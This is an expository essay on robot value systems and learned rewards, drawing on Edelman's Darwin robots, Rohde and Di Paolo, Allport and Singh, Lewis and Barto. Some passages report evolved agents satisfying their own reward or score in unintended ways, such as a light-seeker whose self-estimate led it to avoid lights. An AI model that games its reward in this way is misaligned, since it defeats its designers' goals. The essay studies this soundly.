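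This reasoning assumes that a movement needs a value signal to become a lasting part of behaviour. That is true of any robot whose connections change only when such a signal arrives, but not of every robot. Some organised behaviour requires neither values nor learning.

Pfeifer and Scheier describe small robots called Didabots, which have an infrared sensor on each side. Their only rule is to turn away from whichever side detects something. In an arena with scattered polystyrene cubes, they collect most of the cubes into a few clusters in about 20 minutes. A Didabot cannot detect a cube directly in front of it, so it pushes the cube along until another cube at its side makes it turn away. This leaves the two cubes together, which makes a third more likely to end up near them.

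No Didabot has a value for clusters. The clusters are a by-product of avoiding obstacles, and moving the sensors to the front stops the clustering. The rule and the sensor positions were there from the start, so this is not a chance movement becoming a habit. The lifting robot's circling similarly came from three built-in reflexes, without any value for going round things.

Repetition may better explain why a robot keeps a movement it first made by chance. In Hebbian learning, a connection grows stronger whenever the cells at both ends are active together, without a separate signal marking the change as good. A robot that learned this way could become more likely to shake things because it had shaken them before. But it would strengthen useless and harmful movements just as readily, so it would need some other way to lose them, such as fatigue or competition between movements.

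Infants show some signs of this effect. In a classic task, they reach several times for an object in one place and then keep reaching there after it has moved to another. Pfeifer and Scheier cite experiments by Linda Smith and colleagues in which this bias was stronger the more often an infant had reached for the first place. The bias disappeared when the infants were upright rather than sitting, and other researchers found that attaching a weight to the infant's arm also removed it. These results suggest that the bias is partly a habit of making a particular movement. They don't rule out reward, because an infant who reaches for a toy usually gets it.

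If the prism chicks' displaced pecks mostly missed the grain, success can hardly explain why the pecks converged. Practice alone or maturing muscles and nerves might explain it. But the chicks were refining a movement they already had, so the experiment doesn't show that repetition can establish a new one.

A value signal is therefore not the only possible way to keep a movement. But unlike repetition alone, it can favour a useful movement that has happened only once or twice over a useless one that happens often. Rutkowska's question about infants remains open, since nobody has shown which of these processes makes them slap and shake things.

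### Specific values and general values

Edelman's value "seeing is better than not seeing" is less vulnerable to her objections than a value for grasping, because it specifies neither an object nor a movement. Evolution would also have to supply fewer built-in values, since one preference for visual stimulation could support many skills.

The value that guides the eye does not entirely escape the objection that it is a built-in goal, because it still defines success, and the eye settles once an object is in the centre of its view. In Darwin III, this value also acts only on connections that control the eye. If it acted on the arm as well, it could reward behaviour that nobody had listed. For example, the arm might pull a cloth off an object by chance, which would bring the object into view and so strengthen the movement. The robot could then learn to remove cloths, even though no value scheme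 was designed for that behaviour.

Slapping would be harder to learn this way, because a slap often knocks an object out of view, which would make the value signal negative. Shaking a rattle might add some visual stimulation, but a value for seeing would not respond to the sound. To cover these cases, a robot would need a broader value, such as one that rewarded any change in what it sees, hears or feels. Rohde and Di Paolo quote Rutkowska, who wrote in 1997 that more flexibility "requires some more general purpose style of value".

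The robot's builders, Pfeifer and Scheier, recognised that such a value would have a drawback. Their book *Understanding Intelligence* (1999), as Rohde and Di Paolo report, describes a trade-off between specific and general value systems. A very specific one gives little flexibility, and a very general one does too little to narrow down what the robot might do.

An imaginary arm with 20 equally likely movements illustrates both problems. One movement lifts a cylinder, and 12 of them, including the lift, a slap and a shake, move it. If the value scheme rewards only lifting, the arm needs 20 attempts on average to get its first signal. If the scheme rewards any movement of the cylinder, the arm needs fewer than two attempts on average, but 11 times out of 12 that first signal will strengthen a movement other than the lift. The arm could easily develop a habit of slapping the cylinder and seldom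 pick it up.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what else the designer builds in. If the arm had a reflex that closed the gripper on contact, more of its movements would end in a lift, and a general value would guide it better towards lifting. A robot can also have several values. Sporns and Edelman, quoted by Rohde and Di Paolo, allow that value systems might interact or form "hierarchies of specificity". For example, a broad value for touching things might keep an infant busy with objects, while a narrower one for getting food to the mouth favoured grasping. Combining values in this way would make the trade-off less severe, but someone would still have to explain where each value came from.

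As late as 2010, Merrick found few studies comparing how well different value systems motivated robots to explore and learn, so there was little evidence about how much guidance each kind of value provides. The trade-off between specific and general values is plausible as a general principle, but it doesn't tell a designer how specific a value should be for a particular body and task. One proposal for avoiding the trade-off is to reward the robot's learning progress rather than any particular outcome.

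### What survives of the objections

The claim that a value scheme predetermines behaviour is too strong, because a general value could support behaviour that the designer never thought of, such as pulling off the cloth. That is enough to answer the weak form of the question about built-in values, which is only whether unforeseen goals can arise.

Rutkowska's objection is much stronger against the idea that a fixed value scheme could produce a new final value. If connections change only in response to the scheme's signal, a movement becomes more likely only when it leads to something the scheme already rewards or happens to come just before it. The robot that removes cloths would be pursuing a derived goal. If removing them no longer brought anything into view, and the robot could still learn, it would have no lasting reason to continue.

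Rohde and Di Paolo go further and argue that fixed value systems make new values impossible. They say that a system that always applies the same criteria can work only in situations that share the regularities under which it evolved. Their robot's drift away from the light shows a second difficulty: the meaning of its estimate depended on its behaviour, so a change in behaviour could make the estimate misleading even though the rule behind it stayed the same. They conclude that designers can keep a value signal's meaning stable only by separating the value system from the rest of the robot and fixing its criteria in advance, and that this also prevents the system from producing new values.

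## Value signals that change with experience

Rohde and Di Paolo argue that a fixed value scheme cannot produce new values. A designer can instead let the scheme itself learn, as Edelman's group did in the robots that came after Darwin IV. Each robot still had a few innate values, but experience could change what triggered the value signal, so an initially neutral stimulus could later count as good or bad.

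### How a neutral stimulus gains value

Darwin III learned by changing the connections that moved its eye and arm. Friston and colleagues simulated a nervous system in which the value signal also changed the connections leading into the value system. A stripped-down version of the idea needs two equations:

$$v(t) = r(t) + \sum_k a_k\,x_k(t), \qquad \Delta a_k = \eta\, v(t)\, e_k(t)$$

Here $r(t)$ is the innate part of the value signal, such as the response to food. The activity of cue *k*, such as a light or a tone, is $x_k(t)$. The strength of that cue's connection to the value system is $a_k$, which starts at zero. As before, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $e_k(t)$ is a fading trace, this time of the cue's recent activity.

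Suppose a light flashes one time step before food arrives. The food produces a value signal of 1, the learning rate is 0.2, and the light's trace has faded to 0.5. The light's connection to the value system grows by 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1. After more pairings, the connection might reach 0.5. The light has then acquired value, because a flash triggers a value signal of 0.5 before any food appears.

The light can now train other behaviour. If the robot happens to press a switch that turns on the light, the value signal strengthens pressing, even if no food follows. If a tone regularly sounds one step before the light, the tone's connection to the value system grows by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 on the first occasion, although food has never followed the tone. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning. It lets a robot learn a long sequence of actions from the end backwards, because each step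 that acquires value can reward the step before it.

In the simulation by Friston and colleagues, an eye learned to foveate, and it did better when the inputs to its value system could change. This is probably because a stimulus that regularly precedes success can trigger the value signal earlier, while the traces of the responsible movement are still fresh. The model also learned to respond differently to different sounds without any direct reward for doing so. It did so even when the training included a slight punishment, so an acquired value can outweigh a small innate negative value.

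*Plasticity in value systems and its role in adaptive behavior* (Sporns, Almassy and Edelman, 2001) describes a mobile robot, Darwin V, whose value signal changed with experience. The robot explored a space containing striped objects, which "tasted" good, and objects with blobs, which "tasted" bad. At first only taste triggered the value signal. Over time the sight of an object came to trigger it too, and the robot could accept or reject objects by sight. When a sound reliably came before a bad-tasting object, the robot learned to reject the object on hearing the sound.

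The researchers also disabled the acquired part of the value system. The value signal then stopped moving to earlier stimuli, and the robot's learned avoidance faded quickly. Acquired value therefore helped maintain the behaviour as well as establish it.

### Darwin VII and the taste of metal cubes

Jeffrey Krichmar and Edelman used the same principle in the robot Darwin VII, which they described in 2002. Edelman (2007) gives the details in *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices*. The robot had a wheeled base about 40 cm across, a camera, two microphones and a gripper. It moved around a black-walled enclosure containing 6 cm metal cubes, each with white stripes or blobs on top. The gripper measured a cube's electrical conductivity, which served as taste. Striped cubes conducted well and tasted good, while cubes with blobs conducted poorly and tasted bad. When the robot's flashlight shone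 on a cube, the cube emitted a tone, at 3.9 kHz for stripes and 3.3 kHz for blobs.

A computer simulated the robot's nervous system, which had 19,556 units and about 450,000 connections. Each unit represented the average activity of about 100 neurons. The taste sensors had fixed connections to the value system and to two motor areas, one for accepting a cube and one for rejecting it. Units for sight and hearing also connected to the value system and both motor areas, but these connections could change and were at first too weak to trigger any behaviour.

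By default the robot drove forward. When it came across a cube, it closed its gripper and tasted it. The taste triggered acceptance or rejection directly and also activated the value system, whose effect on learning built up gradually and peaked about a second later. The value system strengthened or weakened the connections from the visual and auditory units that had been active. The robot acted once one motor area was sufficiently more active than the other. After enough cubes, the sight of stripes could activate the motor area for acceptance, so the robot no longer had to wait for the taste.

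Edelman's group trained seven versions of Darwin VII with the same body and general anatomy but different random starting connections and histories. At first, each robot picked up good and bad cubes equally often. After ten cubes of each kind, the robots responded correctly more than 90% of the time, gripping the striped cubes and backing away from the ones with blobs. In recordings that Edelman presents, the value areas of a trained robot responded to a striped cube before the gripper had touched it.

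Darwin VII's preference for stripes is a better example of a derived goal than Darwin IV's sorting of blocks by colour. The designers built in detectors for lines and blobs and a preference for conductive metal, but no preference for either pattern. Experience made the sight of stripes work as a value, and this affected which cubes the robot approached. If the designers had painted blobs instead of stripes on the cubes it was built to prefer, the robot would have learned to prefer blobs.

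### What happens when the reward stops

Testing whether Darwin VII had also acquired a new final value would require removing the taste, letting the robot keep learning, and checking whether it still sought out stripes. Edelman mentions a related experiment in which the group switched the good and bad tastes and the robot learned the new pairings, so its preference was not permanent. But stripes tasted bad after the switch, so the experiment doesn't show whether the robot would have kept seeking them out if they had no taste. Edelman reports no trial with tasteless cubes.

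He reports something closer to a removal test for a later robot, Darwin X, which had to find a hidden platform in an enclosure of about 5 by 4 metres, using coloured strips on the walls as landmarks. An infrared sensor triggered the value signal when the robot reached the platform. The median search time fell from 532 seconds in the first four trials to 224 seconds in the last four. When the researchers removed the platform, the trained robot still searched mainly where the platform had been, as rats do in the same test. This is good evidence of memory, but a robot with only a derived goal would also be expected to keep searching after failing once to find the platform.

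The result of a longer test on any such robot depends heavily on the learning rule. Under the two equations above, the light would never lose its acquired value. Each flash triggers a value signal when the light's own trace is strongest, so the signal strengthens the connection that produced it. Starting from 0.5, the connection grows by a fifth with each flash and passes 3 after ten flashes without food.

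A robot with this rule would pass the removal test. Nobody gave it a value for lights, yet it seeks the light more and more, even though the food is gone and its connections can still change. Strictly by the definition, it has a new final value. This is a trivial way to get one, since the growth comes from a loop in the equations, but it shows that a machine that starts with a built-in value can, in principle, gain new final values.

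Other learning rules give the opposite result. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a standard rule for the value $V$ of a cue:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(R_t - V_t)$$

The prediction error is the reward received, $R_t$, minus the value expected, $V_t$. If the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the food stops coming, a cue's value falls from 0.5 to about 0.05 after ten presentations. Psychologists call this decline extinction. *Neuromodulation and plasticity in an autonomous robot* describes a robot that learned to produce a value signal resembling the prediction error. When an expected reward failed to appear, the robot generated a negative signal at exactly the time the reward was due. Such a signal would tend to undo the value a cue had acquired.

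Extinction also requires the learner to encounter the cue without the reward, and avoidance can prevent this. A robot that backs away from every cube with blobs never tastes one, so its dislike might last indefinitely even after the cubes stop tasting bad.

### Rats that work for a signal of food

In a common animal experiment, rats first learn that a light predicts food. The experimenter then gives them a lever that turns on the light but delivers no food, and they press it repeatedly. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, points out that this result is ambiguous, because the rats may want the light for itself or may press because they still expect food.

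In 2005 Parkinson and colleagues tested whether rats value a cue for sugar water in itself or only as a means to the sugar. Once the rats had learned that the cue predicted sugar water, the researchers gave them sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them sick and put them off the sugar. If the rats had wanted the cue only for the sugar, they should have lost interest in it, but they still pressed a lever to get it. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself.

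Cues further removed from the food can depend even less on its value. In an experiment by Rescorla, animals first learned that a visual cue predicted food, then that a tone predicted the visual cue. When he reduced the value of the food, they stopped responding to the visual cue but kept responding to the tone. But he measured only automatic responses, and nobody seems to have checked whether animals would also work to hear such a tone after the food had lost its value.

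Extinction suggests that these results don't show new final values, although they appear to. Rigoli notes that a cue gradually stops motivating choices if an animal keeps encountering it without any innate reward. A plausible explanation of both findings is that the animal stores a value for the cue and doesn't recalculate it whenever the food changes. Making the sugar unpleasant would then leave the stored value unchanged, but repeatedly encountering the cue without a reward would lower it. The rats that pressed for the cue may therefore have been acting on an outdated value.

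Even innate rewards can have outdated values of this kind. In a 1992 experiment by Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. He then fed some of them until they were full. As long as pressing produced nothing, the full rats pressed as much as the hungry ones. When pressing delivered food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials, having learned that food was worth little to them when they were full.

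Extinction may not erase an acquired value completely. A dog that has stopped salivating to a bell can start again in a different place or after some time has passed. Rigoli suggests that acquired rewards might also survive in this way, but says researchers have yet to test it. On the present evidence, an acquired value falls between a simple derived goal and a new final value, because it can become independent of the current worth of the original reward but usually still needs some reward in the long run.

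### Mill's money and Allport's sailor

Human motives seem to go further. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the example of money, which is valuable only for what it buys, yet some people come to want to possess it more than to spend it. Mill thought people come to want virtue in a similar way. They first value it because it brings pleasure or protects them from pain, and through this association they come to want it for its own sake.

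Mill held that such people still pursued happiness, and that virtue had become part of it because they took pleasure in having virtue or felt pain at lacking it. If he was right, the example is weaker evidence for a new final value than it appears. Their love of virtue no longer depends on its old rewards, but it may still depend on pleasure, which is a built-in criterion. Mill's account does not depend on whether they would still love virtue if it stopped feeling good.

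The psychologist Allport (1937) argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but later sustain themselves, as a tree no longer draws nourishment from its seed. He wrote that the remaining bond with the original motive is "historical, not functional." He was arguing against theories that traced every adult interest to a few inborn drives and held, for example, that a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac drew its energy from the parental instinct.

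One of his examples is a wealthy banker who once worked as a sailor to earn a living and still longs for the sea. Another is a craftsman who cannot bring himself to do careless work, even when high standards cost him money. A third is a mother who at first looks after an unwanted child only because she fears the neighbours and the law. She comes to love him and stands by him even when he grows up to be a criminal and drains her savings.

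In each case the motive has outlasted its original reason, but other built-in rewards could explain this. The banker might find excitement at sea that he doesn't get in his office. The craftsman may enjoy doing something well, and attachment to one's own child is a strong candidate for an inborn value that needs time to develop. The miser is an awkward example for a different reason, since his money has never lost its power to buy things. A miser who kept hoarding banknotes after the government declared them worthless would be much better evidence.

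Allport also cited experiments on rats. Those that had learned a habit when hungry would often perform it when fully fed. In another study, an experimenter twice applied an irritating liquid to rats' ears, four days apart. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often, although no irritation was visible under a microscope. Allport conceded that the study did not establish whether the habit was permanent. The rats also may not have been pursuing a goal, since a movement can persist as a habit even if the animal does not value its result.

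He recognised that ordinary conditioned responses die out if the reward never returns. To explain why human motives last longer, he pointed to phobias and other lifelong reactions that form after a single terrible experience. Avoidance may explain why some of these reactions last. A person who stays out of the water after nearly drowning has few chances to learn that swimming is usually safe, and Darwin V or Darwin VII might never stop avoiding a cube for the same reason.

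Functional autonomy is thus a good description of how people often behave, but Allport does not explain why one motive becomes independent while another fades. Rigoli makes two suggestions that may bear on this. The first is that a stimulus becomes a more valuable reward if it predicts an innate reward in many different settings, as money does, though a more valuable reward need not last longer. The second, which Rigoli calls speculative, is that people generalise from particular rewards to an abstract one. Someone who has won approval for attending services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents might infer that respecting tradition is what matters, and pursue it even in situations that never brought approval. If this happens, it would be a more interesting source of new final values than a self-reinforcing cue, because the person would come to want something that no single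 reward had ever followed.

### A robot that estimates its own success

Learned values in the Darwin robots depend on an innate signal whose meaning stays fixed. Conductivity always counts as a good taste, however the robot has learned to move. In Rohde and Di Paolo's simulated light-seeker, the signal's meaning depended on how the light-seeker moved, and its design shows why the signal went wrong.

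The robot's two on-off light sensors each covered half a circle. One pointed 60° to the left of straight ahead and the other 60° to the right, so their fields overlapped in front of the robot, with a gap behind it.

Rohde and Di Paolo bred populations of 30 such robots. Their score multiplied the quality of the driving by the quality of the robot's estimate of its own success. In slightly simplified notation, the second part was

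$$F_E=\sqrt{\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{e(E,c)}{e(\bar c,c)}\right)\cdot\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{e(\dot E,\dot c)}{e(0,\dot c)}\right)}$$

Here $E$ is the robot's estimate, $c$ is its actual closeness to the light, and $\bar c$ is the average closeness over the trial. The function $e$ adds up squared errors, and dots indicate rates of change. A robot scored zero if its estimate was no better than a constant guess, or if the estimate tracked changes in closeness no better than a guess of no change.

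Evolution could have added up to five extra neurons between the sensors and the outputs. The robot that Rohde and Di Paolo analysed had none, and its method was typical of the most common solution. Ignoring the small amount of noise in the sensors, it had four responses:

| Position of the light | Sensors on | Movement | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30° of straight ahead | Both | Nearly straight, drifting right | About 0.5 |
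| To the left | Left only | Turns left | About 0.8 |
| To the right | Right only | Turns sharply right | Close to 0 |
| Behind, in the gap | Neither | Slowly forwards, drifting right | Close to 0 |

When a new light appears to its right, the robot turns until the left sensor detects it. Both sensors are now on, so it drives almost straight towards the light. The robot drifts to the right as it drives, so the light gradually moves left, out of the right sensor's range. The robot then turns quickly left until both sensors detect the light again, and repeats the process. As it gets closer, the straight stretches become shorter and it spends more of its time with only the left sensor on. When it arrives, it circles the light anticlockwise.

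When this robot's left sensor is off, the robot usually has not found the light yet. When both sensors are on, it is approaching the light, and the left sensor is on alone more often as it gets closer. Averaged over a short period, the estimate therefore rises as the distance falls, even though neither sensor measures distance. The estimate is sometimes wrong, because a light that happens to appear on the robot's left produces a high estimate while it is still far away. Rohde and Di Paolo prefer to call this justified optimism, since the robot is about to reach the light.

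The estimate tracks success only when the robot drives this way. A robot that keeps a light directly to its left gets the top estimate of 0.8 whether it circles 10 units away or 100. Once the estimate had replaced the fitness function, selection favoured any change that kept the light on the left, including changes that stopped the robot from coming closer, so the robot came to avoid lights within 50 generations, although its connections had changed only slightly.

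Another experiment helps to explain the speed of the decline. Rohde and Di Paolo took robots that were already good at finding lights and evolved their ability to estimate success. In some runs the driving could keep evolving, and in others they froze it. On average, the robots with frozen driving did better at both tasks. Rohde and Di Paolo had expected the opposite, because driving that kept evolving could adjust to make estimation easier. Small changes in driving were enough to spoil a good estimate. If the estimate also controls which changes survive, a slightly worse estimate can select slightly worse driving, which makes the estimate worse still.

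Rohde and Di Paolo also let the estimating neuron send signals back to the rest of the network. In some of the resulting robots, light-seeking depended on this neuron, but it merely passed on an inverted copy of the right sensor's signal, which helped the robot turn left at the right moment. An experimenter would see the neuron's activity rise as the robot succeeded, and would see the robot fail when the neuron was disabled. These findings would wrongly suggest a value system. The same caution applies to brain cells that become active at important moments, although Rohde and Di Paolo do not deny that such cells matter for learning.

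### Must a value signal be either fixed or unreliable?

Rohde and Di Paolo call an embodied value system a contradiction in terms. They conclude, in effect, that a value signal that depends on behaviour will drift as learning changes that behaviour, while one that designers fix and isolate cannot adapt to a changing body or generate new values.

The experiment is too narrow to support such a general conclusion. Evolution had selected the estimate for accuracy given how the robot already drove, but never for its effects when used to guide learning. If it had, robots whose estimates led them away from the light would have left few descendants, and a signal that was harder to satisfy in the wrong way might have evolved. Experiments on evolved rewards address that possibility.

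The task also required no learning during the robot's life. The original robot found lights well with fixed connections, so using the estimate to change them could improve its performance only a little but harm it a lot. Rohde and Di Paolo acknowledge in a footnote that follow-up experiments would need a task that requires long-term adaptation.

Rohde and Di Paolo's choice of sensors made drift especially likely. If the robot could have sensed brightness, its estimate could have risen as it got closer, whatever route it took. Darwin VII's sense of taste is similarly robust, since a cube conducts electricity equally well whether the robot approaches it from the left or the right. Signals differ in how much they depend on behaviour, and a designer can choose one that depends on it very little. Rohde and Di Paolo accept that experimenters can fix a signal's meaning in a robot by controlling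 the conditions tightly. But they worry about living bodies, whose parts grow, wear out and replace their materials. A small change might alter what a value signal indicates, and the rest of the body would be unable to detect it.

An animal with several innate signals has some protection when one of them is misleading, as long as the signals rarely fail together. Sweetness normally indicates useful food, but when the rats in Parkinson's experiment became sick after drinking sugar water, they stopped liking it, although taste alone would have led them to keep drinking.

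Darwin VII also doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dilemma. Its response to taste is fixed, but its responses to sights and sounds develop through experience and can change if the associated tastes change. This avoids much of the drift while still allowing acquired values. But it doesn't refute the claim about new values, because everything Darwin VII learns to value gets its value from taste.

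### Norms that come from staying in operation

Di Paolo's alternative has no separate part that assigns value. It belongs to enactivism, an approach in the philosophy of mind which holds that things matter to an organism because of what it must do to stay alive. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium's metabolism will stop without food. The bacterium needs no internal rule that marks sugar as good, and what is good for it can change if its metabolism does.

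In 2000 Di Paolo published a simulation that captures some of this. He borrowed an idea from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who in the 1940s had built a machine that changed its own wiring whenever certain quantities went out of bounds. Each artificial neuron in Di Paolo's robots had a target range of activity. A neuron's connections stayed the same unless its activity left that range, in which case they changed until the activity returned.

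Di Paolo evolved the robots both to approach lights and to keep their neurons' activity within range. He then swapped their left and right light sensors, a change they had not encountered during evolution. At first the robots drove away from lights. The swap also pushed some neurons' activity out of range, which made their connections change until the network was stable again. After a long period, some robots approached lights again, although no signal had marked approaching light as good.

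The range of comfortable activity looks a lot like another value set by the designer. Di Paolo chose it, and it divides the robot's internal states into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The stability rule disrupts whatever led to a bad state, rather than strengthening whatever led to a good one as a value scheme does. The rule has no connection with lights. Robots returned to light-seeking because breeding had linked it to stability. A robot whose neurons were equally stable in the dark would have no reason to look for a light. Like any very general value, stability provides little guidance by itself, and here the fitness function supplied most of it.

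An enactivist can reply that a living body differs from this robot because a bacterium ceases to exist if its chemistry goes too far out of balance, and nobody had to decide that this would count as bad. When a neuron in the simulation leaves its range, the only consequence is that the code starts to change some connections. Evolution explains how the bacterium came to have its needs, but those needs depend on how its body works now. This is close to Allport's distinction between a historical bond and a functional one. The reply weakens the comparison between an organism's needs and a designer's choices, but Di Paolo's robots still have no needs of their own, since they would keep running in any state.

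Di Paolo later suggested that a robot could have norms of its own without being alive, because a habit might serve the same function as life does in an organism. If a certain way of moving keeps the neurons within their ranges, it preserves the connections that produce the movement. The habit then sustains itself, and after a disturbance the network may change until the habit returns. A habit of seeking some object that developed by chance could persist after whatever first encouraged it was gone, even with learning still switched on. It would fit the definition of a new final value better than anything Darwin VII acquired, because the stability rule does not specify any object.

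A habit can depend on stability without serving it. Even if the robot would stop seeking the object once doing so pushed neurons out of range, it need not be seeking the object for the sake of stability. A miser has to eat to go on hoarding, and he may spend his money when he is starving, yet he does not hoard in order to eat. Di Paolo's light-seekers do not show whether a self-sustaining habit serves stability or only depends on it, because breeding had selected them for seeking light from the start.

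## Fitness functions, evolved rewards and the aims agents learn from them

The fitness function for Di Paolo's light-seekers selected their controllers directly. A fitness function can also select a reward that each agent then learns from. The agent may end up seeking something that matches neither the fitness function nor the reward.

### A robot bred to find the middle of an arena

In 1995 Husbands, Harvey and Cliff, in *Circle in the round*, described a robot that had evolved to find the centre of a circular arena and stay there. Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992), in *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, had already taken apart two simulated robots that evolved for the same task. The simulated arena had black walls and a white floor and ceiling, and it contained nothing but the robot. The robot had two driven wheels, some whiskers and bumpers, and two light sensors that each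 gave a single brightness reading. Its score for a trial was

$$E=\sum_t \exp\left(-s\,|r(t)|^2\right)$$

where $r(t)$ is the vector from the robot to the centre of the floor, and $s$ is a constant that makes the score practically zero near the walls. For illustration, suppose $s$ is set so that a robot at the wall earns 0.01 per time step. A robot halfway to the centre then earns 0.32 per step, and a robot at the centre earns 1.

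Cliff and colleagues started with eight populations of 60 random controllers and bred each population for 100 generations. Every controller had eight trials from random starting positions, mostly near the wall, and only its worst trial counted, so a lucky start could not raise a poor controller's score. The genes also set the direction and width of the light sensors. The connections in the network never changed during a robot's life, so the robots did not learn. In a typical batch of eight populations, three to five improved only moderately, and the others came close to the maximum score.

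The two best controllers behaved almost alike but worked very differently. One had its light sensors 6° either side of straight ahead, drove forwards to the centre and then spun on the spot. The other had them 60° either side, drove backwards, didn't use its left sensor, and held its position by turning in tight circles. The scoring formula didn't specify any of this or even require the robots to use light, and spinning was acceptable only because the formula didn't penalise wasted energy.

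Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997), in *Artificial Evolution*, say a general advantage of the method is that designers need no assumptions about how a robot will achieve something, as long as the score includes the behaviour directly or implicitly. They also recommend a series of increasingly demanding scores, so that designers can steer evolution through the order of the tasks as well as through the formula for each score.

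Rutkowska reports that the analysis of the 1995 robot found no separate sensory and motor subsystems, and she compares its evolved wiring to a "spaghetti junction". Human engineers would probably have given the robot one part for working out where it was and another for driving. No component measured anything like the ratio of the wall's height to the floor's radius, which a designer might have used to identify the centre. In the first of the two 1992 controllers, a unit that began as the input for a touch sensor had become the switch between approaching and spinning.

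Such networks can still be analysed. After removing the redundant units, Cliff and colleagues could follow the first controller step by step. When the robot is near the wall and faces the centre, its sensors take in mostly white floor and ceiling. As it reaches the centre, the dark walls fill more of its view and the readings drop, which lets the robot spin. If it drifts too far from the centre while spinning, the readings change and it approaches the centre again.

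The robot has a goal in the weak sense because it corrects its course in this way, but it isn't obvious what the goal is. The score rewards being at the centre of the floor, whereas the robot keeps itself wherever its sensors give certain readings. In that arena, those readings occur at the centre. Cliff and colleagues warn that both controllers depend on the ratio of wall height to arena width, so in an arena with different proportions the robot might settle off-centre or never settle. The original score had ensured the right outcome only in the conditions where they applied it. They had begun to vary the arena's dimensions during evolution to get controllers that would work in any circular arena.

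### Selection by survival alone

The arena robot inherited all of its behaviour. Evolution can instead supply an internal evaluation function, which then trains the rest of the agent. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether learning could occur if natural selection were the only feedback.

Each agent in their simulated world inherited two neural networks. An action network turned what the agent sensed into a movement, and an evaluation network rated how good the sensed situation was. When a movement led to a higher-rated situation, learning made that movement more likely in similar circumstances. The evaluation network is thus a value scheme much like those in Darwin III, except that no designer chose what it should rate highly.

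Only agents that lived long enough to reproduce passed on their networks, with variations. No one scored the agents. An agent that inherits a high rating for empty ground will train itself to stay where there is nothing to eat, and will probably die without offspring. But an agent that happens to rate food highly will train itself to find food, so its evaluation network is more likely to spread.

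Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one of the two. Agents that can't learn keep the movements they were born with for life, while a population that can't evolve keeps its initial evaluation networks, so agents with bad ones learn the wrong things.

An inner value can therefore arise without anyone writing either the value or a score for it. But learning helps an agent only if its evaluations roughly track what helps it survive and reproduce, and a capable learner with a misleading evaluation network may do worse than an agent that learns nothing. Once evolution has produced an action network that works well from birth, agents also depend less on their evaluation network. Mutations could then damage it with little effect on survival until the world changes and the agents need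 to learn again.

Ackley and Littman still decided what their world contained and what an agent needed to survive and reproduce, and those rules favour some ways of living over others. But they gave up the ability to specify a particular result, such as a robot that finds the centre of an arena. Roboticists therefore have a good practical reason to keep their fitness functions.

Real robots may face a kind of selection that falls between natural selection and an explicit fitness function. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, observes that when a robot does what its users want, later robots are more likely to have the same features. This selection doesn't require a written formula, but it still depends on what people want.

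### The best reward for a given learner

Ackley and Littman's experiment shows that selection can produce useful inner values, but gives no general account of which values those will be. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed one. They defined the optimal reward function as the one that gives a particular learner the highest expected fitness:

$$r_A^{*}=\arg\max_{r_A\in R_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r_A),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

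The definition applies to an agent $A$ with a fixed way of learning and a set $R_A$ of reward functions it could have. In each trial, the agent spends a whole lifetime learning from one candidate $r_A$ in an environment $E$, drawn from the range $P$ that its kind might encounter. The fitness function $F$ then assigns a number to the history $h$ of that life. The best reward function is the candidate with the highest average fitness over many lives.

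The agent never receives $F$ and only tries to collect as much of its own reward as it can. Sorg, Singh and Lewis describe this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* as a separation between the designer's goals and the agent's. One candidate for the agent's reward is a fitness-based reward, given only for events that directly raise fitness. Since this is always among the candidates, the best reward can never do worse than it, and the interesting cases are those where the best reward does better.

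In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment with boxes of food. An agent moves around a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Two of the four corners contain a box, and these corners stay the same throughout the agent's life but vary between lives. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one time step, and the agent must eat in that step, before the food escapes. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds one point of fitness and leaves the agent sated for one step, after which it is hungry again.

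The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions under two conditions. In one, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food in the first half. The table gives the best reward function for each condition and the best one that rewarded only eating.

| Agent's situation | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: best reward for eating only | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best reward for eating only |
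|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
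| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A half-open box is one the agent has just opened. When food is available throughout, the best reward function assigns 0.1 or 0.2 to opening a box, although this adds nothing to fitness. In the other condition, the reward for opening a box is −0.01, which is still better than the −0.05 the agent receives in every other hungry state.

The effect is clearest during the 10,000 steps without food. An agent rewarded only for eating loses 0.01 per step whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. An agent with the best reward function loses 0.05 per step if it stays away from the boxes. If it opens a box every eight steps, it loses 0.05 seven times and 0.01 once, an average of 0.045 per step. This small difference is enough for it to learn where the boxes are and how to get to them. When food appears, it starts eating at nearly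 its full rate, while the other agent still has to learn to go to the boxes.

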